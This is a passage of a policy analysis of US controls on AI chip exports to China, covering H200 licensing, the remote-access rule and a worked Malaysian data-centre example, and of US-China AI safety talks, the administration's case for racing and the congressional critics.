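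Other entries cover equipment for etching, depositing thin films, cleaning and finding defects. They describe what a machine can do, not the customer's business, which makes sense because a factory that can make advanced chips for phones can also make them for missiles.

Companies outside the United States also make this equipment. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that BIS widened its authority over foreign-made machines in December 2024 with a foreign direct product rule. Such a rule applies American law to a foreign-made item because American technology or software was used to make it. A company in South Korea or Singapore may therefore need a licence from Washington to sell its own machine to a Chinese factory. BIS exempted exports from Japan and most European countries, including the Netherlands.

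### Selling the H200 to China

For most advanced chips, BIS starts from a presumption of denial, meaning it expects to refuse an application. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception in January, putting Trump's decision on the H200 into effect. BIS now judges each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, narrowly, with a TPP of 20,800.

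Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay any order in the United States or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. Shipments of a chip model to China and Macau also cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. Nvidia may have sold around two million H200s in the United States, according to an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, cited in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. That would allow up to a million for China.

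Other conditions are meant to keep the chips from the PLA. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, nor for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No such user may have remote access to them. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The buyer needs BIS's agreement to pass on models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, and may not give the military remote access to them.

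The ban on military users thus covers the finished model as well as the hardware, which is sensible because the PLA may not care who owns the chips if it can get the model. But the ban is hard to enforce. An independent American laboratory must conduct tests in the United States on a sample from every shipment. These tests show whether the chips are as powerful as the exporter claims, but not who will use them. To learn that, BIS depends largely on the buyer's account of how it screens its customers. The rule allows BIS to check what exporters certify by any method it considers appropriate, but sets out no inspections of Chinese data centres. Someone could also copy a model without any hardware going missing.

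BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year under the new policy, although one application can cover many chips. A licence does not guarantee a sale, and Chinese companies have several reasons to hesitate to buy. A 25 per cent US tariff adds to the price, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. Delivery is uncertain because American orders come first. Buyers also have to give a foreign government details of their security and their customers, and the history of the H20 shows how quickly Washington can stop sales.

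Beijing is also an obstacle to H200 sales. After Trump announced his decision, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to find out how many H200s they wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* reports that the government later approved imports. But according to Rhodium Group, Beijing is still trying to make China self-reliant by doing without American chips. An official who wants Huawei to succeed has little reason to encourage large orders from Nvidia. Beijing's reluctance may limit sales more than any of the American conditions, and Washington cannot remove it by relaxing its own rules.

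### Renting chips outside China

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, even if the chips go to a third country. Some exporters apparently doubted that this requirement still applied after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using their existing chips "until further notice" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

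But a Chinese company that could not buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia could still rent them from a Malaysian owner. BIS had decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). CSET pointed out this gap after the 2023 rules.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the sender knows that the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

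"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which takes at least 758 H200s at 15,832 TPP each. Developers use tens of thousands of chips to train the largest models, so a Chinese company could not train one within this limit. It could still adapt an existing model, train a smaller one or run a service for a fair number of users.

The operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading its customers over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that the threshold also applies across "linked data centres", which share work and data over a network. The rule still applies if a foreign manufacturer has built the American chip into its own server. A data centre that starts with only local customers needs a licence if it later supplies Chinese companies above the threshold.

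Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for shoppers or videos for viewers. It does not regard them as the same kind of security threat.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of chips being sent on from these countries to China too high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

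BIS says it set the threshold because rented chips could be used to produce models for weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. But the rule applies even to Chinese companies with no connection to the PLA, so it is a measure against Chinese AI as a whole.

It is not a complete ban, since BIS will consider remote-access applications case by case. Oddly, it also still allows Chinese companies to build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out in *No Red Flags* (2026). American agencies can at least inspect those data centres.

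The remote-access rule also fits poorly with the policy on the H200. A million H200s, the most that Nvidia could sell to China on the estimate above, would provide about 1,300 times the computing power at which a foreign data centre needs a licence. In February, before the November rule, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already described the H200 sales and the interest in Congress in restricting remote access as "mixed signals". There is some reason to treat the two differently, because a sale to China sends the chips through an American laboratory and gives BIS a list of users, while a rental abroad did neither. But a Chinese company that gets H200s under licence has more freedom than one that rents them, since it has the hardware in its own building.

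Much will depend on enforcement, which remains with the Commerce Department. In response to the new rule, Nvidia has reportedly already told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related projects, according to Nanos and colleagues. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a large power station produces, had ended up in China despite the earlier rules. Smuggling on that scale suggests some sellers will ignore the new rule too.

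### An example: a data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor with 3,000 H200s. When the rule came out, it was already renting them to the following customers:

| Customer | Chips | TPP | Counts towards the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer in Beijing | 900 | 14,248,800 | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a software company in Shenzhen | 300 | 4,749,600 | Yes, because of its parent |
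| Chinese online shop, for product recommendations | 500 | 7,916,000 | Probably not, as a recommender system |
| Malaysian banks and hospitals | 1,300 | 20,581,600 | No |

The first two customers have 18,998,400 TPP between them, so the owner needs a licence by 17 February to keep serving both. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, which leaves some doubt about whether an owner has to add its Chinese customers together. This doesn't matter here, because the developer in Beijing is over the threshold on its own.

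The owner could avoid the licence by cutting the number of chips it rents to the developer from 900 to 450. Together, the two customers would then have 750 chips and 11,874,000 TPP, just below the threshold. Moving the other 450 chips to a second building would not help if the owner linked the two sites and kept renting all 900 to the developer.

If the online shop stopped recommending products and began training a chatbot on its 500 chips, the exception would no longer apply. The three Chinese customers would together have 1,250 chips and 19,790,000 TPP, and the owner would need a licence. To notice the change, the owner has to know what its customers are doing with the chips, but many cloud companies promise their customers privacy.

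Suppose the owner orders another 1,000 H200s. The supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. If the supplier knows that the data centre serves Chinese companies above the threshold, the remote-access control applies as well. If an American cloud company owned the data centre, the shipment would be exempt from the Malaysian licence requirement as long as the supplier reported it, but not from the remote-access control.

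The Chinese developer can rent 700 chips from this owner and 700 more from an unrelated company in Thailand. If the two sites have no link and no other Chinese customers, neither passes the threshold. Training one large model on two separate groups of chips would be harder, but the developer could easily use them to run a finished model or test several small ones.

### Distillation and open-weight models

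The chip rules are much less useful for controlling AI models themselves. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for the trained parameters of some advanced models. In November BIS removed that category and most of the rest of the rule. The conditions on H200 sales still limit who may receive a model, but only if it was trained on chips sold under those licences.

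A developer can collect what it needs for distillation by sending the stronger model many questions, without access to the model's parameters. According to Wiley Rein, BIS has traditionally held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they cannot download it. A Chinese developer that questions an American model over the internet would seem to be in much the same position. The November rule narrows the old exemption for rented computing power, but its licence requirements apply to chips, not to a model's answers.

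That leaves much of the defence to the companies that own the models. They can check who their customers are, limit the number of questions and look for accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk. But a developer can spread its questions over thousands of accounts or go through a reseller, and many of its questions will look like any other customer's. BIS could put a developer it caught on the Entity List, but the developer would already have the answers. Any of these measures would apply to Chinese AI companies in general, since a question doesn't show whether the resulting model will end up with the PLA.

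Export controls apply to what leaves the United States, so they don't cover Chinese open-weight models coming in from abroad. To restrict those models, the government would have to use other powers, such as its power to decide what software federal agencies and their contractors may use. Such restrictions might protect American users from hidden flaws or reduce their dependence on Chinese developers, but the PLA could still download the models.

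## The administration's case for leading, setting the rules and keeping safety talks separate

The Trump administration's argument for the chip rules, like the rules themselves, extends far beyond the PLA. Officials do not appear to have made the full argument in one place, but its main claims are clear from a 2025 strategy document and from Bessent's speeches and interviews. They argue that AI is a race and that the leading country will decide the terms on which everyone else uses the technology. They also argue that China discusses AI's dangers with Washington because the United States is ahead. In their view, those talks can continue while Washington denies China chips, because they concern accidents and misuse, which threaten both countries.

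The last claim fits poorly with the other two. If China comes to the talks because of the American lead, the talks depend partly on the race.

### A race to set the terms

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is the fullest statement of the race argument. Introducing the plan, the White House said the country was in a race "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In the international chapter, officials set the goal of spreading "American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". They warned that countries unable to buy American AI would turn to rivals.

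Selling AI abroad can spread American rules without a treaty, because customers accept many of the seller's choices along with the product. If a finance ministry in Africa builds its tax service on an American model running on American chips, the developer decides which requests the model refuses, and the US government decides how secure the data centre must be. Switching to a Chinese system five years later would mean rewriting the ministry's software and retraining its staff.

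The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025 to promote such sales, according to Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership*. Under the Action Plan, groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, applications and standards. Commerce selects among the groups, and agencies such as the Export-Import Bank help arrange deals that meet American security requirements. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave details at a summit in India in 2026, including a "national champions" initiative to bring in partner countries' leading AI companies, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The initiative may appeal to governments that want their own AI industry.

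The think tank CNAS (2025) pointed out that Biden had relied more heavily on controlling chip exports. His plan for worldwide licensing had angered allies. Trump's officials put more weight on selling but kept the restrictions. The White House wanted allies to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill", or sell China what American companies may not. It suggested using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule to get them to comply. It gave "geostrategic competition and national security" as its reasons for denying computing power to adversaries, so by its own account the restrictions are partly meant to help win the race.

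The plan criticised most existing work on international AI rules. It said that bodies such as the United Nations and the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had too often favoured burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce Departments to promote approaches that "reflect American values" and "counter authoritarian influence". Its international chapter did not propose talks with China about shared dangers. The track for safety talks emerged from trade diplomacy the following year.

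The idea of an American-led coalition to write AI standards came, at least in public, from AI companies. On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders had a closed lunch with AI executives in Évian-les-Bains, France. According to an unnamed source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them that countries should cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and should exclude China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing".

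Executives and officials discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global standards at the summit, where Trump held a press conference with Bessent beside him, according to Curi and Caputo. The summit lunch produced nothing binding, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The administration has therefore associated itself with the effort, but there is little sign yet of an organisation behind it.

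Allies had a new reason to hesitate because, the week before, the administration had barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, citing an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic could comply only by suspending the models for every customer, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said on his way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". At the lunch he reportedly agreed that the United States could take a leading role in setting standards. Both positions make sense for a country that wants American models but fears losing them overnight. The order gave Washington's partners a practical reason to build alternatives, which works against the purpose of the export programme.

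In May, Bessent had already linked the contest over rules to the talks with China, telling CNBC that Washington would take American practices and values to the world. He presented this as a result of the American lead, according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). By that account, the safety talks are also a way to win the contest over rules, since it would be easier to persuade other countries to adopt standards that China had accepted.

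### The lead as the reason China talks

In the same interview, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead of China in AI. He argued that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and he did not think there would be any discussions if China were in front, according to The Daily Signal.

He did not explain why. Perhaps the country that is behind has more to fear. Anthropic's Mythos had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and a government without such a model might want to know what it can do and who can get access to it. The leader may also have something to teach, such as how to test a model before release. Or Bessent may have meant that China would see no need to talk if it led, but then he would have to explain why the United States leads and still talks. His November phrase about the "responsibilities of leadership",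 which The Straits Times reported, may be an attempt to do so.

The record on AI cannot show whether an American lead makes China more willing to negotiate, because the United States was ahead in both 2024 and 2026. Nuclear diplomacy gives the idea little support. Washington and Moscow began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969, when Soviet missile forces were catching up with American ones. In 2020 China refused to join American and Russian nuclear talks, saying that its own arsenal was far smaller. Its weaker position made it less willing to negotiate. The comparison is imperfect because those talks were about limits on weapons. A country that is behind may reject a limit that would keep it behind but still welcome a warning about an accident.

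If Bessent is right, the restrictions help the talks by protecting the US lead that keeps China interested in them. Trading a chip control for a safety promise would then weaken China's reason to keep talking. This is probably the administration's best argument for refusing to negotiate over chips.

The same argument implies that the talks may not last. In May Bessent called China "substantially behind us", although the Commerce Department estimated that one leading Chinese model was only about eight months behind. By 9 September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) took this as a sign that Washington was anxious that Beijing was catching up. In November Bessent said the Chinese were "probably many years behind", but he was talking about chips. He also mentioned that Chinese companies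 had ordered few H200s, which is poor evidence of weakness because Beijing discourages such orders. Bessent's reasoning suggests that if the gap in models closes, China will lose interest in talking just as its systems become as dangerous as American ones.

### What separation requires

Bessent made the plainest case for keeping safety talks separate from competition on 20 November, after the Shenzhen meeting. He said the human-control understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race for AI supremacy would not affect it, according to AsiaOne. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead and the government had curtailed remote access. He called the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so he seems to regard the race as a safety measure.

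The logic behind separation is that two rivals can both gain from avoiding an accident even when each wants to deny the other an advantage. Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose an AI accident would cost each country 100 points. Without an incident channel there is a 10 per cent chance of one, and with a channel the chance falls to 6 per cent. The expected loss for each country falls from 10 points to 6. Suppose also that American chip controls cost China 20 points and benefit the United States by 20. China's position is then as follows:

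| | No incident channel | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls in force | −30 | −26 |
| No chip controls | −10 | −6 |

China would rather have no controls, but the channel leaves it 4 points better off with or without them. If it refused the channel out of anger over chips, it would lose those 4 points and would not recover the 20 it loses to the controls. The United States also gains 4 points from the channel in either case, so neither government has to trust or like the other for this to work.

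The reasoning depends on conditions that may not hold, including that what happens on one track does not change the stakes on the other. If a shortage of chips led Chinese developers to skip safety tests, for example, the controls would raise the risk of the accident that the safety channel is meant to contain. Some subjects also belong to both tracks. Before the New York talks in September, Bessent told Curi and Caputo that he expected the talks to cover open-weight models. These are a safety problem because nobody can recall them after release, but they are also the main way Chinese developers win users abroad, so limiting them for safety would also hurt China commercially.

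Bessent also said he wanted to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems". That aim is hard to reconcile with a programme to build an alliance on American technology and a standards coalition without China. He may have meant only that the two countries' systems should remain able to work together.

Another condition is that neither side bargains with one track to win concessions in the other. In the example, China could threaten to stay out of the channel unless Washington lifted the controls. China would gain 20 points if the threat worked and lose 4 if it failed, so the threat would be worth making if it had a better than one-in-six chance of success. Washington should refuse, because it would be giving up 20 points to save 4. But if China asked only for a short delay to one new control, worth 3 points to the United States, Washington would do better to agree. Separation is therefore easier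 to defend against large demands than against small ones, and small favours are also the hardest for outsiders to detect.

One way to prevent such trades is to give the negotiators no control over licences, because that makes licences harder to offer in a deal. On the day Bessent announced the AI talks in Beijing, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips. Bessent said he did not know about the approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department, according to The Daily Signal. By November, however, Bessent's Treasury was helping to direct the chip rules, which removed that protection.

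The talks must also reveal little that is useful to a military. If they gave China military knowledge worth 5 points, at America's expense, the United States would lose more than the 4 points it gained. A message that a company has lost control of an agent reveals little. The exchange on testing models that Bessent described on 10 November could reveal more, because a good test of whether a model can break into a power grid partly describes how to do it.

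The example also assumes that each government cares about its own losses, not only about who is ahead. The channel helps both countries equally, so a government that wants only to widen the gap would gain nothing from it. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China won comes close to that view. Taken literally, it would leave no reason for a safety track, since even a serious accident would matter little compared with losing the race. He probably did not mean it literally, because he made the remark two weeks before a summit and went on to negotiate the channel.

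Bessent's claim about human control is harder to accept than the general logic. Speed is an advantage in war, and waiting for human approval gives up some of that speed. A strict promise to keep humans in charge would limit how the two armed forces compete, so it would have a good deal to do with competition. His claim holds for the loose wording he described, but would become less true if the two sides tightened that wording.

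### Disagreements inside the administration

Trump has been much less enthusiastic about AI safety than the officials who negotiate for him. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before he met Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) compares these remarks with Bessent's proposal for an incident channel and concludes that the public and private positions do not fully match.

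Trump's and Bessent's positions can be partly reconciled. A guardrail in Trump's sense limits what American companies may build, while an incident channel only requires someone to report an incident. An administration could consistently reject all limits and still want such a channel. But Bessent himself told CNBC in May that the two sides would discuss "AI guardrails", so the difference does not come only from how reporters described the talks. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder how far Trump would support a commitment that Bessent had negotiated, particularly one that placed requirements on American developers.

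The dispute over chips was more bitter. Sources told Curi and Caputo that at a meeting in the White House Situation Room on 5 November, Bessent asked Lutnick why Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and Lutnick said he would look into it. The sources said that other officials had been pressing him since autumn 2025 and that he had spent a year undoing their efforts because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Commerce said the exchange never took place.

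Eight days later Bessent made the complaint himself on television. Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, called it an unusually public rebuke. Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should not get any Nvidia chips "above H100s". But BIS had been willing since January to license the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A week later Bessent described the H200 as the best chip China could buy and credited Trump with a "very firm line". He may have misspoken the first time, but it is strange for a senior official to get this point wrong during a dispute about it.

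Reports suggest that Bessent, who negotiates with China, wanted tougher controls than Lutnick, who runs them. Bessent pushed for enforcement a few days before a summit, as keeping talks separate from controls would require, while Lutnick seems to have weighed each restriction against relations with Beijing. There is reason for caution, because much of the story comes from unnamed officials and the two men have been rivals since both wanted to run the Treasury. After the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, everyone involved also had a motive to blame someone else for the delay.

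Trump did not clearly take a side. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*, he told reporters on 16 November that one adviser "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blowup with China", and that he understood both and would make a decision. The Washington Post had reported that Trump had already told Lutnick three times to pursue further restrictions. If so, it is unclear what he still had to decide. Commerce announced the remote-access rule the same day, and by 20 November Bessent was playing down the quarrel and saying everyone was following the president's instructions.

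Trump has also shown that he is willing to bargain with security measures. In May he called a pending $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip with China", but Secretary of State Marco Rubio insisted in June that the sales were not up for negotiation. The dispute does not involve AI, but keeping safety talks separate from AI restrictions depends on the president accepting that some security measures are not negotiable.

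### The proposal to slow down

Some of the strongest criticism of the administration has come from the companies responsible for the American lead. On Saturday 12 September Amodei called on developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", a statement the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quoted in order to attack it. Altman agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both men wanted the United States and China to pace development together (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). In June Amodei had asked the G7 to keep China out of a coalition on models and chips. That request is compatible with his call for joint pacing, since a government can withhold technology from a rival and still seek an agreement with it on limits.

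Amodei proposed a gradual version of the idea to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Roytburg, countries would begin with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Washington has asked for very little by comparison. It has used its lead to obtain an exchange of views and a warning line, neither of which affects how fast anyone builds more capable systems or how carefully they test them.

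Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he said that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. Chinese state media described the campaign as an American strategy of containment, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry called for "open and inclusive development" of AI and warned against "fear-mongering".

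Trump and the Chinese media disagree about who would benefit, but each describes a real danger, depending on the terms. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind. If both countries agreed to stop at today's best American level, China would reach that level in eight months and the American lead would disappear. If both instead agreed to work at half speed, Chinese developers would need 16 months to reach that level, and China would stay behind for longer. Negotiators might find terms between these two, but neither government has shown any interest in looking for them.

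Trump's allies have also called the executives' fears overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The charge of self-interest has some force, since a slowdown could protect leading firms from new competitors and, as Roytburg noted, extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few rich companies. But executives can benefit from a rule and still be right that it is needed. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any pause loses the race.

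A better argument officials could make is that neither country can yet verify a slowdown. A slowdown is worth having only if both sides keep to it, and neither can see inside the other's data centres well enough to know, so one side could cheat in secret and gain months on the other. An incident channel, by contrast, works even if the two sides distrust each other, because a government that receives a false alarm can ignore it. Amodei's plan partly meets the verification objection by starting with small agreements and verification, so rejecting an immediate slowdown does not justify refusing to work on ways to verify one.

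Keeping safety talks separate from competition also rules out discussing the pace of AI development, because pace is what the two countries are competing over. The administration can discuss how to report an accident or stop a criminal from stealing a model, but not whether both countries are moving too fast to test their systems properly. If haste is a main cause of accidents, the talks can help the two governments respond to accidents but do little to make them less likely.

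## The case that talks weaken the restrictions

Keeping the talks separate from the restrictions works only if officials who want a good summit are still willing to annoy Beijing, and many in Congress doubt that they are. Some of these critics would rather not talk to China about AI at all. Others accept the talks but want Congress to write the chip controls into law so that negotiators cannot trade them away.

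Senators were divided in May when Semafor collected their reactions to Bessent's announcement of the talks. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to see the details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks because he wanted some kind of international agreement.

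Kim does not oppose talks, but he also wants tighter controls. He sponsors a bill to keep chipmaking machines out of China. On 23 September, the day Xi arrived in Washington, Kim joined Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Elizabeth Warren at a news conference to demand votes on export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

Washington could also meet the demands of two former officials and keep talking. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, has called for a "complete ban" on selling advanced chips there, according to *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, wants to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are barred from buying. Burns was ambassador when the two governments met in Geneva in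 2024.

### Controls that wait for a summit

Schumer said in September that Trump "could take action today" to keep advanced AI out of China's hands, and urged him to draw a hard line with Xi. The concern is that officials who want a successful summit will put off anything that might spoil it. New controls rarely have deadlines, so they are easy to postpone by a month. The chips that reach China in that month attract much less attention than a cancelled summit would.

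Frequent summits make this worse. Trump and Xi met in September and November and planned to meet again in mid-December. If officials had held back new controls for the six weeks before each meeting, they would have had less than two weeks to act between 12 August and mid-December. They were not that strict, since the remote-access rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, but by then the Nvidia scandal had made waiting politically damaging.

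The best evidence for this argument is Lutnick's reported reluctance to put Megaspeed on the Entity List for fear of escalating the trade war. The company had reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia, Chinese Espionage, and the AI Race*. That averages about $165 million a month, so even a short delay in listing it could matter.

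Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its own "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. An Entity List entry for Megaspeed would have applied to those sellers too.

McGuire himself puts much of the blame on the Commerce Department, which he said in November had "effectively outsourced export control enforcement to the private sector" and so put short-term business ahead of security. Warren made a similar criticism when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. She asked how he had raised profits by endangering national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).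 If they are right, enforcement would have been weak without any summit, and cancelling the AI talks would not fix it.

Officials could delay restrictions to protect any talks that a president wants to succeed, including talks purely about safety. But Lutnick reportedly feared a trade war, and officials would have much less to lose if a dialogue covered only AI.

### Trading chips for other goods

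Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls, our national security, to the Chinese". Warren said that Congress should set export policy by law rather than leave it to talks between the administration and China that include technology executives. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that Huang, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Apple's Tim Cook were expected at Xi's state dinner, and that the same group had been in Beijing in May.

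A trade negotiator has reasons to offer a chip licence. It costs the government no money, officials can issue it quickly, and an American company will welcome it. Any harm to security comes later and is hard to trace to one sale. The benefits of a deal on rare earths or farm exports are easier to see and arrive while the negotiator is still in office.

The suspension of the subsidiaries rule after Busan shows that Washington has made this kind of trade. The H200 is a weaker example of Schumer's complaint about bargaining with Xi, and fits Warren's complaint about corporate influence better. Trump let Nvidia sell the chip in China in return for a cut of the revenue, so the payment came from an American company, not Beijing. Beijing also seems hardly to have wanted the chips, since H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026,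 according to Roll Call.

White House spokesman Kush Desai rejected Schumer's charge, saying the administration had "implemented the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and accusing Democrats of standing by while Biden let critical technology flow abroad. But a government with strict export controls can still trade one of them away.

The objection that talks weaken the restrictions applies only when negotiators can offer concessions on something other than safety. Engineers comparing ways to test a model have no export licences to give away. The objection does apply to the actual talks, because they are part of the trade negotiations. Moving the dialogue to the State Department would help, though the president could still trade away restrictions at a summit.

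### What Beijing may gain from talking

Some sceptics distrust China's reasons for joining talks. James Lewis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a US think tank, said before the September summit that Xi wanted to see whether he could "extract concessions from Trump at minimal cost" and use them to gain an advantage. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), Lewis also said that China's past commitments had mostly come to nothing. He was speaking about the whole summit, which also covered Taiwan and trade, but his point can be extended to AI. If Washington holds back a control while it waits for China to keep a promise, Chinese developers can go on buying and renting chips.

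Beijing could gain time from any kind of talks, but only if Washington chooses to hold back controls while they continue. Washington can avoid this by issuing controls on a schedule independent of the talks, as the administration says it does.

Blumenthal worried that Chinese officials might learn how American laboratories test their models or what the newest ones can do, and pass that knowledge to developers or the PLA. Whatever its military value, there is Chinese interest in the models themselves. Semafor noted a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. The refusal also shows that talking to China does not oblige a company to hand anything over.

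Some former officials argue that the United States would be the one to learn from the talks. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint" at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She said talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Without them, she argued, Washington would lose a way to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

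Her argument, like Blumenthal's, appeals to an interest in security. If Chinese officials kept raising one kind of equipment, for example, that might indicate to BIS which control was working. Washington may also gain more from the exchange than Beijing, because China can already learn a great deal from American research papers, company reports and congressional hearings, while its own government publishes much less about its AI failures.

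This reply has problems. Chinese officials who hear that Washington wants to exploit their vulnerabilities have good reason to say little. If finance and trade officials lead the talks, they may also miss technical hints that a specialist would catch. Neither government has published enough about the September meeting to show who learned what. Blumenthal and Chu both describe effects that any talks could have, and which effect is larger probably depends on who attends and how well they prepare.

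### Promises that nobody can check

The sceptics' last argument is that an unverifiable promise restrains only the country that keeps it. Elly Rostoum, a colleague of Lewis, cited a mid-2010s deal to stop the two countries hacking each other. If the deal ever had any effect, she said, "that's pretty much gone now".

In their September 2015 deal, Xi and President Barack Obama promised only that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. They did not rule out ordinary espionage. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell around that time, but the decline had begun before the deal, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. This is a discouraging precedent for AI because companies could at least look for intruders on their own networks, whereas an outsider has no comparable way to check whether a human approved a Chinese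 drone's target.

Sceptics can also argue that the United States would find it harder to cheat than China would. An American programme that broke a promise on military AI would have to get past government lawyers and inspectors, and an official who objected could go to Congress or a newspaper. The PLA faces much less scrutiny of this kind. If both countries promised that an officer would review every target for two minutes, and only China secretly broke the promise, Chinese forces would have a two-minute advantage at the start of a war.

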